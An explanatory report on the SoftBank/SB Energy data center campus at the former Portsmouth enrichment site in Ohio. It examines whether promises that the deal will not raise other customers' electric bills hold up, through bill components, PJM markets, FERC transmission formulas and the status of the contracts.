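# AEP Ohio and the Promise of No Added Customer Costs in the Portsmouth Data Center Deal

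## The deal, the companies and how an Ohio electric bill is made up

The PORTS Technology Campus is a planned data center development on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, in Pike County, southern Ohio. On March 20, 2026, the US Departments of Energy and Commerce, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio announced a partnership to build it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), the plan combines 10 gigawatts (GW) of data centers with 10 GW of new power generation, 9.2 GW of it gas-fired. It also includes $4.2 billion of work on transmission, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power over long distances. AEP Ohio (2026) said in a news release the same day that it expected power to begin flowing to the site in 2029. Officials said the project would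 add nothing to other customers' electric bills. Testing that promise requires knowing what goes into those bills and who decides each part.

Running at its full 10 gigawatts (GW) all year, the campus would use about twice as much electricity as all 1.5 million of AEP Ohio's present customers combined. The utility sells about 44.3 million megawatt-hours a year, according to an AEP Ohio fact sheet (2025), which is an average draw of about 5.1 GW. The ratio to those customers' peak demand is smaller, because their peak is well above their average. A data center also rarely draws its full rating every hour of the year. The fact sheet gives average household use as 885 kilowatt-hours a month, so 10 GW around the clock would supply more than eight million such homes.

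The campus is less dominant when compared with the wider power system, but it is still large. AEP Ohio's parent, American Electric Power (AEP), serves customers in 11 states, and its executives described it as a 37 GW system on an October 2025 earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale power markets in 13 states and Washington, DC, had 184.8 GW of installed generating capacity at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Ohio State Infrastructure Report* (2026). The campus would equal a little over 5 percent of that capacity. The same report includes a forecast for large new loads in AEP's part of Ohio of 1.7 GW in the summer of 2026, 6.1 GW in 2030 and 13.7 GW in 2035.

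The project's figures have changed since March. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that by late October AEP was counting a 10.4 GW SB Energy data center among its contracted loads. *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, which calls the project Flagship in its papers, was by then planning to study roughly 10 GW of data centers alongside about 10.2 GW of gas plants, a gigawatt more gas than in the March announcement. Rounding both to 10 GW is accurate enough for following the costs.

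### What each party does

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant was on a list of 16 federal sites where the Department of Energy could invite technology companies to build, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. SB Energy, a SoftBank Group company, is leasing federal land there from the department and has agreed to help fund the cleanup of the old plant, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The first phase covers 189 acres. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) reports that the full project also includes nearby private land and that the campus has joined a federal program of coordinated permitting timetables.

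The Department of Commerce brings in money from the U.S.-Japan trade agreement, which would provide $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for the gas plants.

SB Energy, the company at the center of the deal, plans to build the power plants and the campus and has committed to pay for the $4.2 billion of transmission. OpenAI joined the venture in August 2026 alongside SB Energy, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Department of Energy. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) put the construction period at six years. If that schedule holds, the campus will still be under construction when the first power arrives in 2029.

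AEP Ohio is responsible for the power lines. The new lines will run at 765 kilovolts, AEP's highest voltage, and the company says such a line can move six times as much energy as a 345-kilovolt line. One of them, the Baku-Gavin line, would run about 51 miles. AEP Ohio Transmission Co., an affiliate of the utility, proposed it to the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that approves routes. The board scheduled a public hearing for October 27, according to Salley (2026), in *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*.

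A utility normally makes its profit on equipment like this. Regulators let it collect a yearly sum for each asset, called the revenue requirement, which covers operating costs, depreciation, taxes and a return on the money invested. So AEP has a reason to want the lines built, whoever pays for them. In March AEP Ohio left the details of payment open, saying that it and SB Energy would present their "proposed cost-recovery approach" to regulators later.

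### What an AEP Ohio customer pays for

An Ohio electric bill has three main parts: generation (making the power), transmission (moving it long distances) and distribution (delivering it over local wires to the meter). Generation is typically about half the bill, according to *Understanding Your Ohio Electric Bill*, a guide from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents household utility customers.

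AEP Ohio's September 2025 fact sheet put the average household's monthly cost at $181.51, or about 20.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Generation would account for about half of that, or roughly $90. *Electricity Prices in Columbus, Ohio*, from the think tank Third Way, gives a lower 2025 average of $149. It puts generation at 51 percent of the bill and transmission at 20 percent, but its shares for the three parts add up to more than 100 percent, so the transmission figure is only a rough guide.

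AEP Ohio has less influence over the price of generation than over any other part of the bill. Ohio deregulated electricity in 1999, and utilities there no longer generate power for most consumers. A household can choose a competitive supplier or buy through a group organized by its local government. If it does neither, AEP Ohio buys power for it through default service, formally called the Standard Service Offer. According to an AEP Ohio customer guide, the utility delivers the power over its wires in every case and passes on the cost of default supply "dollar-for-dollar", with no profit.

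The default price comes from an auction in which wholesale companies compete to supply a share of the default customers. The auction manager, the consultancy NERA, starts with a high price and lowers it each round until the companies are offering no more supply than the customers need. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), which regulates what Ohio utilities charge retail customers, approves the result. It approved the March 2026 auction for supply from June 1. The winning companies have to obtain the power in PJM's markets, as competitive suppliers do, so they base their bids on prices there, which the commission does not set.

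Two of those markets matter here. In the energy market, PJM uses power plants roughly in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, until it has met demand. The most expensive plant it needs tends to set the price they are all paid. A new 10 GW customer pushes that price up by making PJM use more expensive plants, though new plants with low or moderate costs push it back down. PJM reports that Ohio's hourly prices in 2025 were generally in line with the PJM average, so an Ohio household is exposed to supply and demand across the whole region as well as in its own county.

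The capacity market pays plants to be available in a future year. PJM estimates how much capacity the region will need at its peak, plus a reserve, and holds an auction to buy it. Suppliers then recover the cost from their customers. The auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28 both ended at the price cap, at $329.17 and $333.44 per megawatt per day. At the higher price, each kilowatt of capacity costs about $122 a year. A household responsible for 3 kilowatts of the peak would pay around $30 a month for capacity, before PJM's adjustments for reserves. PJM bought 134,316 megawatts of year-round capacity for 2027/28, at a total cost of about $16 billion.

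Prices in this auction tend to rise with demand and fall when more power plants are available. The generation part of many AEP Ohio bills rose by $27 a month in the summer of 2025 because of an imbalance between supply and demand, according to AEP Ohio's *Ohio Power 2025 Base Case Proposed Settlement*. That increase came years before the campus could draw any power, but it gives some idea of how much bills could rise if 10 GW of demand came without matching supply. Bills could fall instead if the gas plants came first, or if SB Energy had spare capacity and sold it as promised.

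A very large customer such as a data center could also affect default service in a narrower way, by dropping its own supplier and returning to the default rate. Companies bidding in the auction would raise their prices to cover that risk, and households would pay more. On August 5, 2026, PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio to prevent this. A data center must now give 180 days' notice before it returns, and AEP Ohio must buy its power separately and assign it the entire cost. The order keeps data centers out of the households' auction but can't keep them out of PJM's markets, where the companies supplying those households also buy power.

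Transmission works differently because regulators set its price to recover a known cost. Utilities own the lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates what they may charge for them. AEP's customers in several states share many of these costs, broadly according to how much each group uses at peak times. AEP Ohio then collects its share through the Basic Transmission Cost Rider. A rider is a charge that changes separately from the main rates, and this one appears in the April 2026 tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026), which PUCO oversees.

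A new customer can raise or lower this charge. Let R be the yearly revenue requirement for the shared lines and D the peak demand of everyone paying for them. The charge per unit of demand is R/D. A new customer who adds costs r and demand d changes it to (R + r)/(D + d). The charge falls if r/d is less than R/D, meaning the new customer adds less cost per megawatt than the system's current average.

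In an invented example, a cost of $2 billion a year shared over 20 GW of demand comes to $100 per kilowatt. If another 10 GW of demand adds $0.5 billion to the yearly cost, the charge falls to about $83, but if it adds $1.5 billion, the charge rises to about $117. If SB Energy paid for its own lines in full and also paid the ordinary charge for using the rest of the system, r would be close to zero for everyone else and their charge would fall. This is the best case for the government's claim that the project will help to lower local rates, and it depends on SB Energy making both payments and on the 10 GW of demand materializing.

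Transmission charges were already rising. Ohio customers will pay roughly $3 billion for transmission in 2026, after a 15-year climb, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Ohio Customers Face Another $3 Billion Transmission Hit in 2026* (2026). The association, whose members buy a lot of power, mostly blames "supplemental" projects, which utilities propose themselves and which PJM does not require for reliability. That explanation fits less well with PJM's figures for 2025 alone, which show $1.04 billion of supplemental projects in Ohio and $2.71 billion of projects to fix reliability problems. A higher transmission charge in 2029 would not by itself show that the campus had caused the increase. To show that, one would have to identify the cost of the campus's lines within the charge.

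PUCO controls distribution more directly than any other part of the bill, but the campus has little obvious connection with it. A site that takes power at 765 kilovolts does not need the poles and transformers on a residential street. The recent change in distribution charges was also small. A settlement AEP Ohio filed in January 2026 would take $1.22 a month off the charge for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. However, the distribution schedules include AEP Ohio's special tariff for data centers, which governs what such a customer owes the utility when its plans change.

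### Four routes to other customers' bills

Cost could reach other customers by way of the lines, the power plants, market prices or the failure of the project.

The transmission lines are the most direct way the deal's costs could reach other customers. They would cost $4.2 billion, more than the total of about $3.9 billion for all the Ohio projects in PJM's 2025 regional plan. AEP would pay for the lines and then recover the money, with a return, through rates that FERC regulates. Any cost that SB Energy did not cover could pass to the other customers who share AEP's transmission costs, some of whom are outside Ohio.

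The cost of the gas plants would not pass automatically to households in the same way. SB Energy is not a utility with its own customers to charge, and AEP Ohio would not own the plants. PJM's rules also require a power plant's developer to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect it. Households would pay for the plants themselves only if an arrangement such as a contract or a special charge required customers to support them.

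Market prices could rise without such a decision. If the campus drew more from the grid than its plants supplied, energy and capacity would cost more for every buyer in the affected part of PJM, and suppliers would pass the increase on to customers without any mention of Piketon on the bill. This could happen even if SB Energy paid the full $4.2 billion, so it is the hardest of the four to rule out by contract.

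The project's failure would matter most for the transmission lines, because AEP has to commit money to them years before the campus uses its full 10 GW, and transmission equipment stays on a utility's books for decades. If SB Energy cancelled the campus or built only half of it, the unpaid part of the lines' cost would become a stranded cost, meaning the remaining cost of equipment built for a customer that has left, shrunk or never arrived. SB Energy's guarantees would cover that cost, AEP's shareholders would absorb it, or regulators would let AEP collect it from other customers.

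## What was promised and which agreements stand behind it

The Department of Energy and AEP Ohio each put out a news release on March 20, and their promises about customers' costs differ. The department's promise was the broadest. AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, spoke only about the transmission lines, and AEP Ohio's claim was narrower still, about what Ohio residents pay for transmission.

| Who made the statement | Wording | What it covers | What would make it false |
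|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Energy | Power for the campus "at no cost to American families" | Any cost to any US household | A household anywhere pays something because of the project |
| U.S. Department of Energy | The grid investment "will help lower local utility rates" | Rates near the site | The lines do nothing to bring local rates below what they would have been |
| Fehrman, in the department's release | New transmission, "all without increasing customer rates" | Rates of AEP's customers | The lines push up a customer's rate |
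| AEP Ohio | SB Energy's payment will "help avoid increases to transmission rates" | Transmission charges of Ohio residents | The payment makes no difference to those charges |

AEP Ohio (2026) made a stronger claim in the headline of its release than in the text. The headline ends with "Without Raising Customer Rates", but in the text the company wrote only that the payment would "help avoid" increases, which could be true even if rates rose somewhat.

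An invented example shows how these statements differ. Suppose that without the campus an Ohio household would pay $150 a month in 2032: $80 for generation, $30 for transmission and $40 for distribution. With the campus, transmission falls to $29 because SB Energy pays for its own lines and also contributes to the rest of the grid. Generation rises to $84 because demand has grown faster than supply. The household now pays $153, or $3 more a month. AEP Ohio's statement is true, and so is Fehrman's if he meant only the effect of the lines, which is how his sentence reads. The department could truthfully say that the lines had helped to lower rates, but its "no cost" promise would be false because the household's total bill had risen.

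AEP customers in other states share transmission costs with those in Ohio. If households in Kentucky paid part of the cost of the lines, AEP Ohio's statement about Ohio residents could still be true, but the department's statement about American families would be false.

All four statements are also about what the project causes, so checking them requires comparing bills with what they would have been without the project. AEP's executives have not always been careful about this. On the company's July 30 earnings call, according to The Motley Fool's *AEP (AEP) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fehrman cited a rate reduction in Ohio as an example of the savings that large new customers bring. A few minutes later he attributed the same reduction to the timing of "regulatory liabilities", money the utility already owed its customers and was paying back, so a cut of that kind would have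 happened without any data centers.

### The commitments, one by one

Along with its release, the department published a fact sheet that breaks the promise into parts. The fact sheet is the department's account of what SB Energy and AEP had agreed or were going to agree to. It does not include the text of any contract, and SB Energy did not sign it, so for each commitment it matters whether another document binds the company.

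According to the Department of Energy (2026), SoftBank Group and SB Energy "plan to build" the 10 GW of generation, which leaves them free to build less, but the same fact sheet later says more firmly that SB Energy "will build" new gas plants. The Japanese funding is for 9.2 GW of gas plants, but Ohio electricity customers are not parties to the trade agreement behind it, and neither the release nor the fact sheet names a source of money for the other 0.8 GW. The department also gave no date by which the plants must run, and no rule that the campus may grow only as fast as they do. If the campus connects first, it will have to draw on the same markets as everyone else until the plants are running.

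The promise to pay for the lines is the most specific commitment, because it has a named payer and a sum of $4.2 billion. The department wrote in one place that SB Energy "committed to paying for that infrastructure" and in another that it will "invest $4.2 billion with AEP Ohio". Under the first wording SB Energy would have to cover any overrun, but under the second, if the lines cost $5 billion, someone else would have to pay the remaining $800 million.

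The March documents also don't make clear who puts up the money at the start. SB Energy could pay as construction proceeds, or AEP could invest its own money, earn a return on it, and collect from SB Energy over many years. AEP's executives seem to expect something closer to the second arrangement, since in July they listed the Piketon lines among more than $10 billion of possible investments on top of AEP's existing spending plan. In that case, other customers are protected only as long as SB Energy keeps paying. Its agreement with AEP would bind SB Energy to pay, but the two companies were still negotiating it in July.

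**Payment whether or not the campus uses the power.** Most of the cost of a power line is the same whether the campus draws 10 GW or 2 GW, so if the customer pays only for the power it uses, much of that cost could go uncovered. A "take-or-pay" contract prevents this by requiring the customer to pay for the amount it reserved.

AEP has contracts like this in other states. Fehrman said in July that signed take-or-pay agreements with large customers would cover up to $16 billion of fixed costs that residential customers would otherwise pay. But the chief financial officer, Trevor Mihalik, said the figure covers only AEP's vertically integrated utilities, which own power plants as well as wires. AEP Ohio is not one of them, so the figure doesn't indicate how much Ohio customers will save, though it is evidence that AEP knows how to write such contracts.

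The department presented a **dedicated data center rate** as the way to make SB Energy pay for unused power. It wrote that SB Energy and AEP "will agree to" a rate structure under which the project pays for the new plants and lines, so the two companies had not yet agreed on it in March. Regulators must also approve what a utility charges. PUCO already has a tariff for large data centers in AEP Ohio's territory, but the department did not say whether the campus would take service under that tariff or get its own terms. The department also did not explain how a rate charged by AEP Ohio would recover the cost of power plants that AEP Ohio will not own.

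During emergencies or major weather events, the project "will temporarily reduce its electricity use or provide backup power," according to the fact sheet. This could help the grid a lot if the whole campus switched off on the worst day of the winter. But the department didn't specify how large the reduction would be, how many hours it would last or who could order it. A cut of 500 megawatts, or 5 percent of the campus's load, would meet the commitment as written. The department also made "the project" responsible, without naming a company.

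**Excess capacity.** SB Energy "committed to making excess generation and transmission capacity available to the grid", but again gave no quantity or price. There may be little excess generation, because the campus's 10.4 GW load at full power would slightly exceed the 10.2 GW its gas plants could produce. Spare power would come mainly in the years before SB Energy finishes the campus and in hours when the computers run below their limit. "Available" presumably means for sale at the market price, so households would benefit only if the added supply lowered market prices.

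Of the six commitments, only the one on the lines is specific enough for an outsider to check whether SB Energy has kept it. The department left out the amounts, dates or conditions needed to check the others.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Department of Energy repeatedly presented these commitments as applying the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Trump administration introduced in 2026. The pledge's main idea is that data center companies should pay for the power and grid equipment they need, so that other customers don't have to. The department sorted the Portsmouth commitments under five headings from the pledge. Three are about cost: building, bringing or buying new power; paying for the equipment that delivers it; and paying whether or not the companies use the power. The other two cover local jobs and help for the grid and the community.

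Neither the release nor the fact sheet names SoftBank or SB Energy as a signatory to the pledge. The department wrote that the project "complies with", "aligns with" and "delivers on" the pledge, which a project can do even if its developer hasn't signed it.

Signing the pledge would probably make little difference to an Ohio household. FERC and PUCO decide what utilities may charge based on laws, tariffs, contracts and their own orders. A pledge to the federal government is none of these, and the department mentioned no penalty for breaking it. Its terms would start to protect customers legally once AEP and SB Energy wrote them into a contract or a regulator put them into a rate.

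The pledge also covers less than the promise of "no cost", because a company could meet all three cost terms and still raise market prices for its neighbors if its new power supply came online late.

The department has one means of enforcement as SB Energy's landlord. It could make payment for the lines a condition of the lease, so SB Energy would risk losing the site if it stopped paying. But in the fact sheet, the department described the cleanup payments as part of the lease agreement and the payment for the lines as part of SB Energy's partnership with AEP Ohio, which suggests that the lease does not require SB Energy to pay for the lines.

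The tenant on the federal land is "an SB Energy-affiliated entity", not SB Energy itself. Developers often set up a separate company for each project so that the parent company isn't liable for the project's debts. If such a company signs the contract with AEP and then runs out of money, AEP can collect from SB Energy or SoftBank only if one of them has guaranteed the payments. The March documents do not mention a guarantee.

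### From a framework to a contract

In March the parties had no final contract for the lines. AEP Ohio's president, Marc Reitter, called the arrangement a "framework", and the company said the investments would happen "when approved". Fehrman's statement that the partnership "unlocks billions of dollars" of transmission without raising rates therefore described what the parties intended.

More than four months later, they were still negotiating. On the July 30 call, Fehrman said AEP was "working towards definitive agreements" with SB Energy, which he called the "prospective offtaker", meaning the customer that would commit to taking the service. Regulatory review would follow the signing. Mihalik expected the companies to sign in the third quarter, which ended on September 30, and said the project would then go into the five-year spending plan AEP was due to present in the fall.

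By late October AEP was treating SB Energy as a customer under contract. Its executives said on October 28 that contracted large loads had risen 22 percent, from 69 GW in July to 84 GW, and Howland attributed most of the increase to the SB Energy campus. The campus's 10.4 GW accounts for about two-thirds of the growth. It also nearly doubles AEP's contracted load in Ohio, which was 12 GW in July. At the same time, AEP raised its five-year spending plan from $78 billion to $100 billion, partly to build generation and transmission for data centers.

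In July Mihalik defined contracted load as load backed by "fully executed" electric service agreements or letters of agreement. If AEP used the same definition in October, SB Energy or an affiliate signed at least one such document between July 30 and October 28. This inference is fairly strong, because AEP's executives told investors in July to expect a signature and AEP then added the load to its contracted total.

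The signed document may not contain the promise to pay for the lines. An electric service agreement sets out how much power a customer will take and what it owes, but a letter of agreement can come earlier and cover less. In Texas, AEP's letters require customers to secure land, complete grid studies and fund the equipment they need, and AEP has collected nearly $2 billion in cash or collateral there for 45 GW of load. At the same rate per gigawatt, a 10.4 GW customer would put up about $460 million, or 11 percent of the cost of the Portsmouth lines. Texas has its own law on large loads, so the Ohio terms may be quite different, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that "contracted" means SB Energy has provided security for the full $4.2 billion.

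The route to approval was also changing. Howland reported on October 14 that PJM planned to study the project using the State Agreement Approach, in which a state asks for new lines and accepts that its own customers will bear the cost. That is an unusual choice for a project promised to cost Ohio customers nothing, and it makes the contract between AEP and SB Energy more important. Federal officials kept promoting the project, and Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh was in Cincinnati to do so the day after Howland's report, according to Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

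### Costs that are not on the electric bill

Taken literally, "at no cost to American families" covers costs to taxpayers as well as electricity costs. AEP's statements about rates don't cover costs to taxpayers. The deal also involves federal land, site cleanup and local tax relief, each of which could help or hurt taxpayers without changing anyone's electric bill.

The department did not state the rent for the land in its release or fact sheet. If SB Energy pays the market rate, taxpayers lose nothing on the lease and may gain from it, but if the company pays less, the difference is a subsidy.

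The department is responsible for cleaning up the old enrichment plant, so SB Energy's commitment to pay for "accelerated cleanup and remediation" could save the government money. The size of the saving depends on whether "accelerated" means that SB Energy will cover work taxpayers would otherwise have funded, or only the extra cost of doing that work sooner. The department gave no dollar figure for this either.

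The $40 million Community Benefits Agreement for the surrounding communities equals about 1 percent of the cost of the power lines. A term sheet for a proposed tax deal with SB Energy contains much larger sums (Pike County, 2026). The Pike County commissioners approved it on November 18. The document is non-binding, and officials had finished it at 1:30 that morning, according to *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026). County officials described it as a basis for public comment before any definitive agreement.

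Under these terms each data center building would be exempt from real property tax for 15 years. In return the company would pay the county, schools and other local bodies a total of $1.5 billion. Of this, $120 million would be due by September 2029 whether or not any building was operating. The rest would be paid annually, at about $5.4 million for each operating building. The $1.5 billion total assumes 17 buildings, with OpenAI as the tenant. If SB Energy built only eight, the local bodies would receive about $770 million over the life of the deal.

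Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much tax the buildings would otherwise owe. With all 17 built, the payments are about $5.9 million per building per year. If the tax rate were 1.5 percent of market value, any building worth more than about $390 million would owe more in ordinary tax than the company would pay for it under the deal. A building holding a seventeenth of a 10 GW campus could well be worth more than that, although much of a data center's value is in computers, which are not real property. But if SB Energy would build elsewhere without the exemption, the county should compare the $1.5 billion with the far smaller amount it collects from the land today.

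The exemption would not cover the power plants or the utility's transmission lines. Local governments could therefore tax the new 765-kilovolt lines as usual, and AEP would include that tax in the lines' revenue requirement.

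## Who pays for the new 765-kilovolt power lines

The $4.2 billion is for new 765-kilovolt lines and four substations, according to the Department of Energy. AEP Ohio's web page for residents, *Piketon Area Improvements Project*, gives the routes. The Baku-Gavin line would cross Pike, Jackson and Gallia counties, and the Hanging Rock-Baku line would cross Pike, Scioto and Lawrence. AEP Ohio is also studying whether a route through Pike, Ross and Pickaway counties is feasible. It wants more than one line so that the grid can keep operating if one fails.

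The lines would hang from steel towers 155 to 200 feet tall, in a cleared strip about 200 feet wide. At that width, the 51-mile Baku-Gavin line alone would need rights over about 1,240 acres.

For a 10 GW customer, $4.2 billion comes to $420 per kilowatt, more than twice the roughly $180 per kilowatt in another recent Ohio proposal. AES Ohio, the utility around Dayton, wants to spend $589.8 million on mostly 345-kV equipment for customers who have asked for about 3.3 GW. The figures come from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Stakeholder Comments and Information Requests* (2026), sent to PJM in July. Longer distances and spare lines could explain much of the gap.

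Federal officials also describe the lines as a regional improvement that will "benefit all ratepayers". That claim could undermine the promise, because the usual argument for spreading a line's cost is that everyone benefits from it. When questioning AEP about a different project, the Consumers' Counsel asked whether anyone had analyzed how much existing customers needed the new equipment. That question is a good test of such claims, because there is little reason for customers to pay for equipment they don't need.

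### How AEP turns an investment into a yearly charge

AEP doesn't have to argue a new rate case each time it finishes a line. FERC has approved a formula for its transmission companies, and every year they enter their latest costs and charge the result. In simplified form the formula is

R = O + D + T + k(P − A)

R is the yearly revenue requirement, O is operating costs, D is the year's depreciation and T is taxes. P is what the utility invested in the line and A is the depreciation it has already collected, so P − A is the investment it has not yet recovered. The rate k is the average of the interest rate the utility pays its lenders and the return FERC allows its shareholders, weighted by how much money each group provided.

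In 2019 FERC approved a settlement that set the base return on equity for AEP's transmission companies in PJM at 9.85 percent. The companies also collected an extra half a percentage point for belonging to PJM. FERC removed this addition for the Ohio companies in December 2022 because Ohio law already required them to belong.

The formula can be applied to the Portsmouth lines by assuming that AEP raises half the money from shareholders at 9.85 percent, borrows the other half at 5 percent, and depreciates the lines over 40 years, and that property tax and operating costs come to 2.8 percent of the investment. Apart from the return on equity, these are round numbers for illustration.

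| Part of the first year's charge | Share of $4.2 billion | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Return to shareholders | 4.9% | 207 |
| Interest | 2.5% | 105 |
| Income tax on the shareholders' return | 1.3% | 55 |
| Depreciation | 2.5% | 105 |
| Property tax and operating costs | 2.8% | 116 |
| Total | 14.0% | 588 |

The carrying rate totals 14 percent, and each percentage point adds $42 million a year to the charge. The charge shrinks as AEP recovers its money, and after 20 years it would be about $405 million if property tax and operating costs stayed the same.

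If SB Energy paid the full $588 million and used 10 GW, it would owe $4,900 per megawatt per month. If the campus ran around the clock, that would add about 0.7 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. This is modest for a company that plans to build $33.3 billion of gas plants, so SB Energy's ability to pay is probably not the main doubt about the promise, as long as the campus gets built.

### Which customers would share the cost

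By default, a finished line goes into the formula and other customers start paying for it. In a brief on AEP Ohio's data center tariff, AMP and Buckeye Power (2025), which supply Ohio's municipal utilities and rural cooperatives, described how AEP adds the lines it builds for data centers to its investment total. This raises the revenue requirement that all its wholesale transmission customers pay, including AEP Ohio, AMP, and Buckeye. They pass the cost on to their own retail customers, which AEP Ohio does through its Basic Transmission Cost Rider.

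A household served by a village utility or a rural cooperative could therefore pay for the Piketon lines without being an AEP Ohio customer. Ohio's 2025 data center tariff, which PUCO (2025) described as a safeguard for other customers, sets minimum charges that data centers owe AEP Ohio. But these retail payments do not automatically reduce what AMP and Buckeye owe for transmission. To protect AMP's and Buckeye's members, AEP would have to keep the lines' cost out of the wholesale transmission charge or subtract SB Energy's payments from that charge.

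How far the cost spreads beyond Ohio depends on why the line is in PJM's plan. FERC's *Order on Cost Allocation Report and Tariff Revisions* (2024) describes the method for large lines that fix a reliability problem. PJM divides half the cost among its zones by their share of total demand, and the other half by how much each zone's customers would use the line, which it estimates with a computer model of power flows. PJM updates the estimate every year, so a zone's share can change long after the line is built. The method covers lines of 500 kV and above and some double-circuit lines of 345 kV and above.

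If the AEP zone had 15 percent of PJM's demand and accounted for 90 percent of the modelled use of the Piketon lines, it would pay 52.5 percent of their annual cost (half of 15 plus half of 90). Customers elsewhere in PJM would pay the remaining $279 million a year.

Lines that a utility builds at a customer's request are usually supplemental projects, which customers in the utility's own zone pay for. The AEP zone covers parts of seven states from Michigan to Tennessee, and AEP spreads the cost of the lines it plans itself across all of them. Customers in other states can therefore help pay for lines in Ohio, but Ohio customers can also have to help pay for lines elsewhere. When AEP presented a request for 1,000 megawatts of new load in Boyd County, Kentucky, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel asked whether Ohio consumers might have to pay for part of the lines.

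The table gives the monthly cost to an AEP Ohio household under each arrangement, assuming the household is responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand. It excludes the campus from the group sharing the cost.

| Who pays the $588 million a year | Peak demand sharing the AEP zone's part | Monthly cost to the household |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | None | $0 |
| AEP Ohio's customers alone | 9.4 GW | $15.60 |
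| The whole AEP zone | 20 GW (assumed) | $7.40 |
| All of PJM, with 52.5% falling on the AEP zone | 20 GW (assumed) | $3.90 |

The 9.4 GW figure comes from AEP testimony that News From The States reported. The article gives it as the state's 2023 peak, but AMP and Buckeye Power put Ohio's peak that year at 29.1 GW, so 9.4 GW is almost certainly AEP Ohio's own peak. Dividing the cost by the electricity AEP Ohio sells, instead of by peak demand, gives a slightly lower $11.75 a month for an average household. Either way, the worst case would add roughly 6 to 9 percent to AEP Ohio's average household bill of $181.51.

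### The lines that other states are helping to pay for

AEP has another set of 765-kV lines under way in Ohio, but nobody has promised that one customer alone will pay for them. Grid Growth Ventures, a company that AEP and the utility group FirstEnergy indirectly control, plans five transmission projects for $1.1 billion. BriefGlance's *PJM Approves $72B Transmission Project for Central Ohio Grid Expansion* gives the length as 300 miles, though the $72 billion in its headline is AEP's company-wide spending plan.

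Because these projects are in PJM's regional plan, customers in Maryland will pay part of the cost. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, filed a protest with FERC and summarized it in *OPC asks federal regulators to reject proposed cost recovery*. The office wrote that data center growth outside Maryland was the main reason for PJM's 2025 plan. It also objected to the return on equity that Grid Growth requested and to incentives that would reduce the venture's risk, which the office considered small to begin with. It asked FERC to deny the application and hold an evidentiary hearing.

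The same office lost a similar argument in 2024. PJM had approved upgrades with a net cost of about $5.1 billion, and the office argued that Virginia's subsidies for data centers had created much of the need. It calculated Maryland's share at $551 million. FERC accepted PJM's division of the cost anyway, but noted that a pending complaint and a court case might still affect it. So under PJM's usual rules, customers in one state can pay for lines that data centers in another state made necessary.

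Some utilities earn a return on a line while they are still building it, and PJM was dividing those early charges according to 2022 demand. The Maryland office also argued in that case that this put too much of the cost on customers outside Virginia, because most of the new data centers were not yet using power.

The same problem could come up in Ohio. If AEP had an average of $2.1 billion invested in the Piketon lines during construction, the return and the income tax on it would be about $183 million a year at the rates assumed above. The campus would have no demand to bill until 2029. Unless SB Energy agreed to pay during construction or AEP waited to collect, other customers would pay those charges until then.

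PJM plans to study the Portsmouth project under the State Agreement Approach, which would keep the cost within Ohio and avoid a repeat of the Maryland dispute. But Ohio customers would benefit only if SB Energy then paid that cost.

Lines like these have also drawn complaints about weak oversight. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, PJM's process for supplemental projects does not require a utility to show that its solution is cost-effective. For one of its three projects, AES Ohio listed the alternatives it had considered as "N/A". In August, the Counsel wrote in its second set of *Stakeholder Comments and Information Requests* (2026) that FirstEnergy and Duke Energy Ohio had not answered its July questions.

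The office of Ohio's ratepayer advocate has had a complaint about local transmission planning before FERC for three years. The office said Ohio utilities planned more than $4.3 billion of local lines without adequate oversight in that time (Howland, 2026, *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*). FERC has since ordered PJM to explain why parts of its local planning process are still reasonable.

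The Consumers' Counsel wants utilities to build in phases, adding equipment as customers commit to using it. AEP could do this at Piketon by finishing one line and waiting for the first buildings before starting the next. Federal officials were already moving faster than that in March, when the Department of Energy announced that high-voltage equipment with long delivery times had been secured, without naming the buyer. SB Energy and AEP were still negotiating their agreement four months later, so whoever ordered the equipment took on some risk before the main contract existed.

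### Cash up front or a charge over decades

SB Energy could keep the promise by giving AEP the construction money as AEP needs it. AEP would then have nothing invested in the lines. In the formula, P − A would be zero, and so would depreciation and the return to shareholders. Other customers would not face the risk of SB Energy defaulting on decades of payments.

A contract that covered only the $4.2 billion would still leave other customers with some of the cost. AEP would owe property tax and have to inspect and repair the towers, which would cost $116 million a year on the assumptions above. If that went into the shared charge for a zone with 20 GW of demand, a household using 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $1.45 a month.

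Alternatively, AEP could finance the lines itself and charge SB Energy the full revenue requirement every year. This would be much better for AEP's shareholders, who would earn about $207 million in the first year and about $4.2 billion over 40 years. SB Energy might prefer it too, because it would not have to provide the cash during construction and a regulated utility can probably raise money more cheaply than a data center developer.

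Most of the evidence suggests that AEP will own and finance the lines. In its March release, AEP Ohio mentioned a "cost-recovery approach", but it would have little to recover if it were paid in advance. In addition, the affiliate that applied to build the Baku-Gavin line makes its money from transmission charges that FERC regulates.

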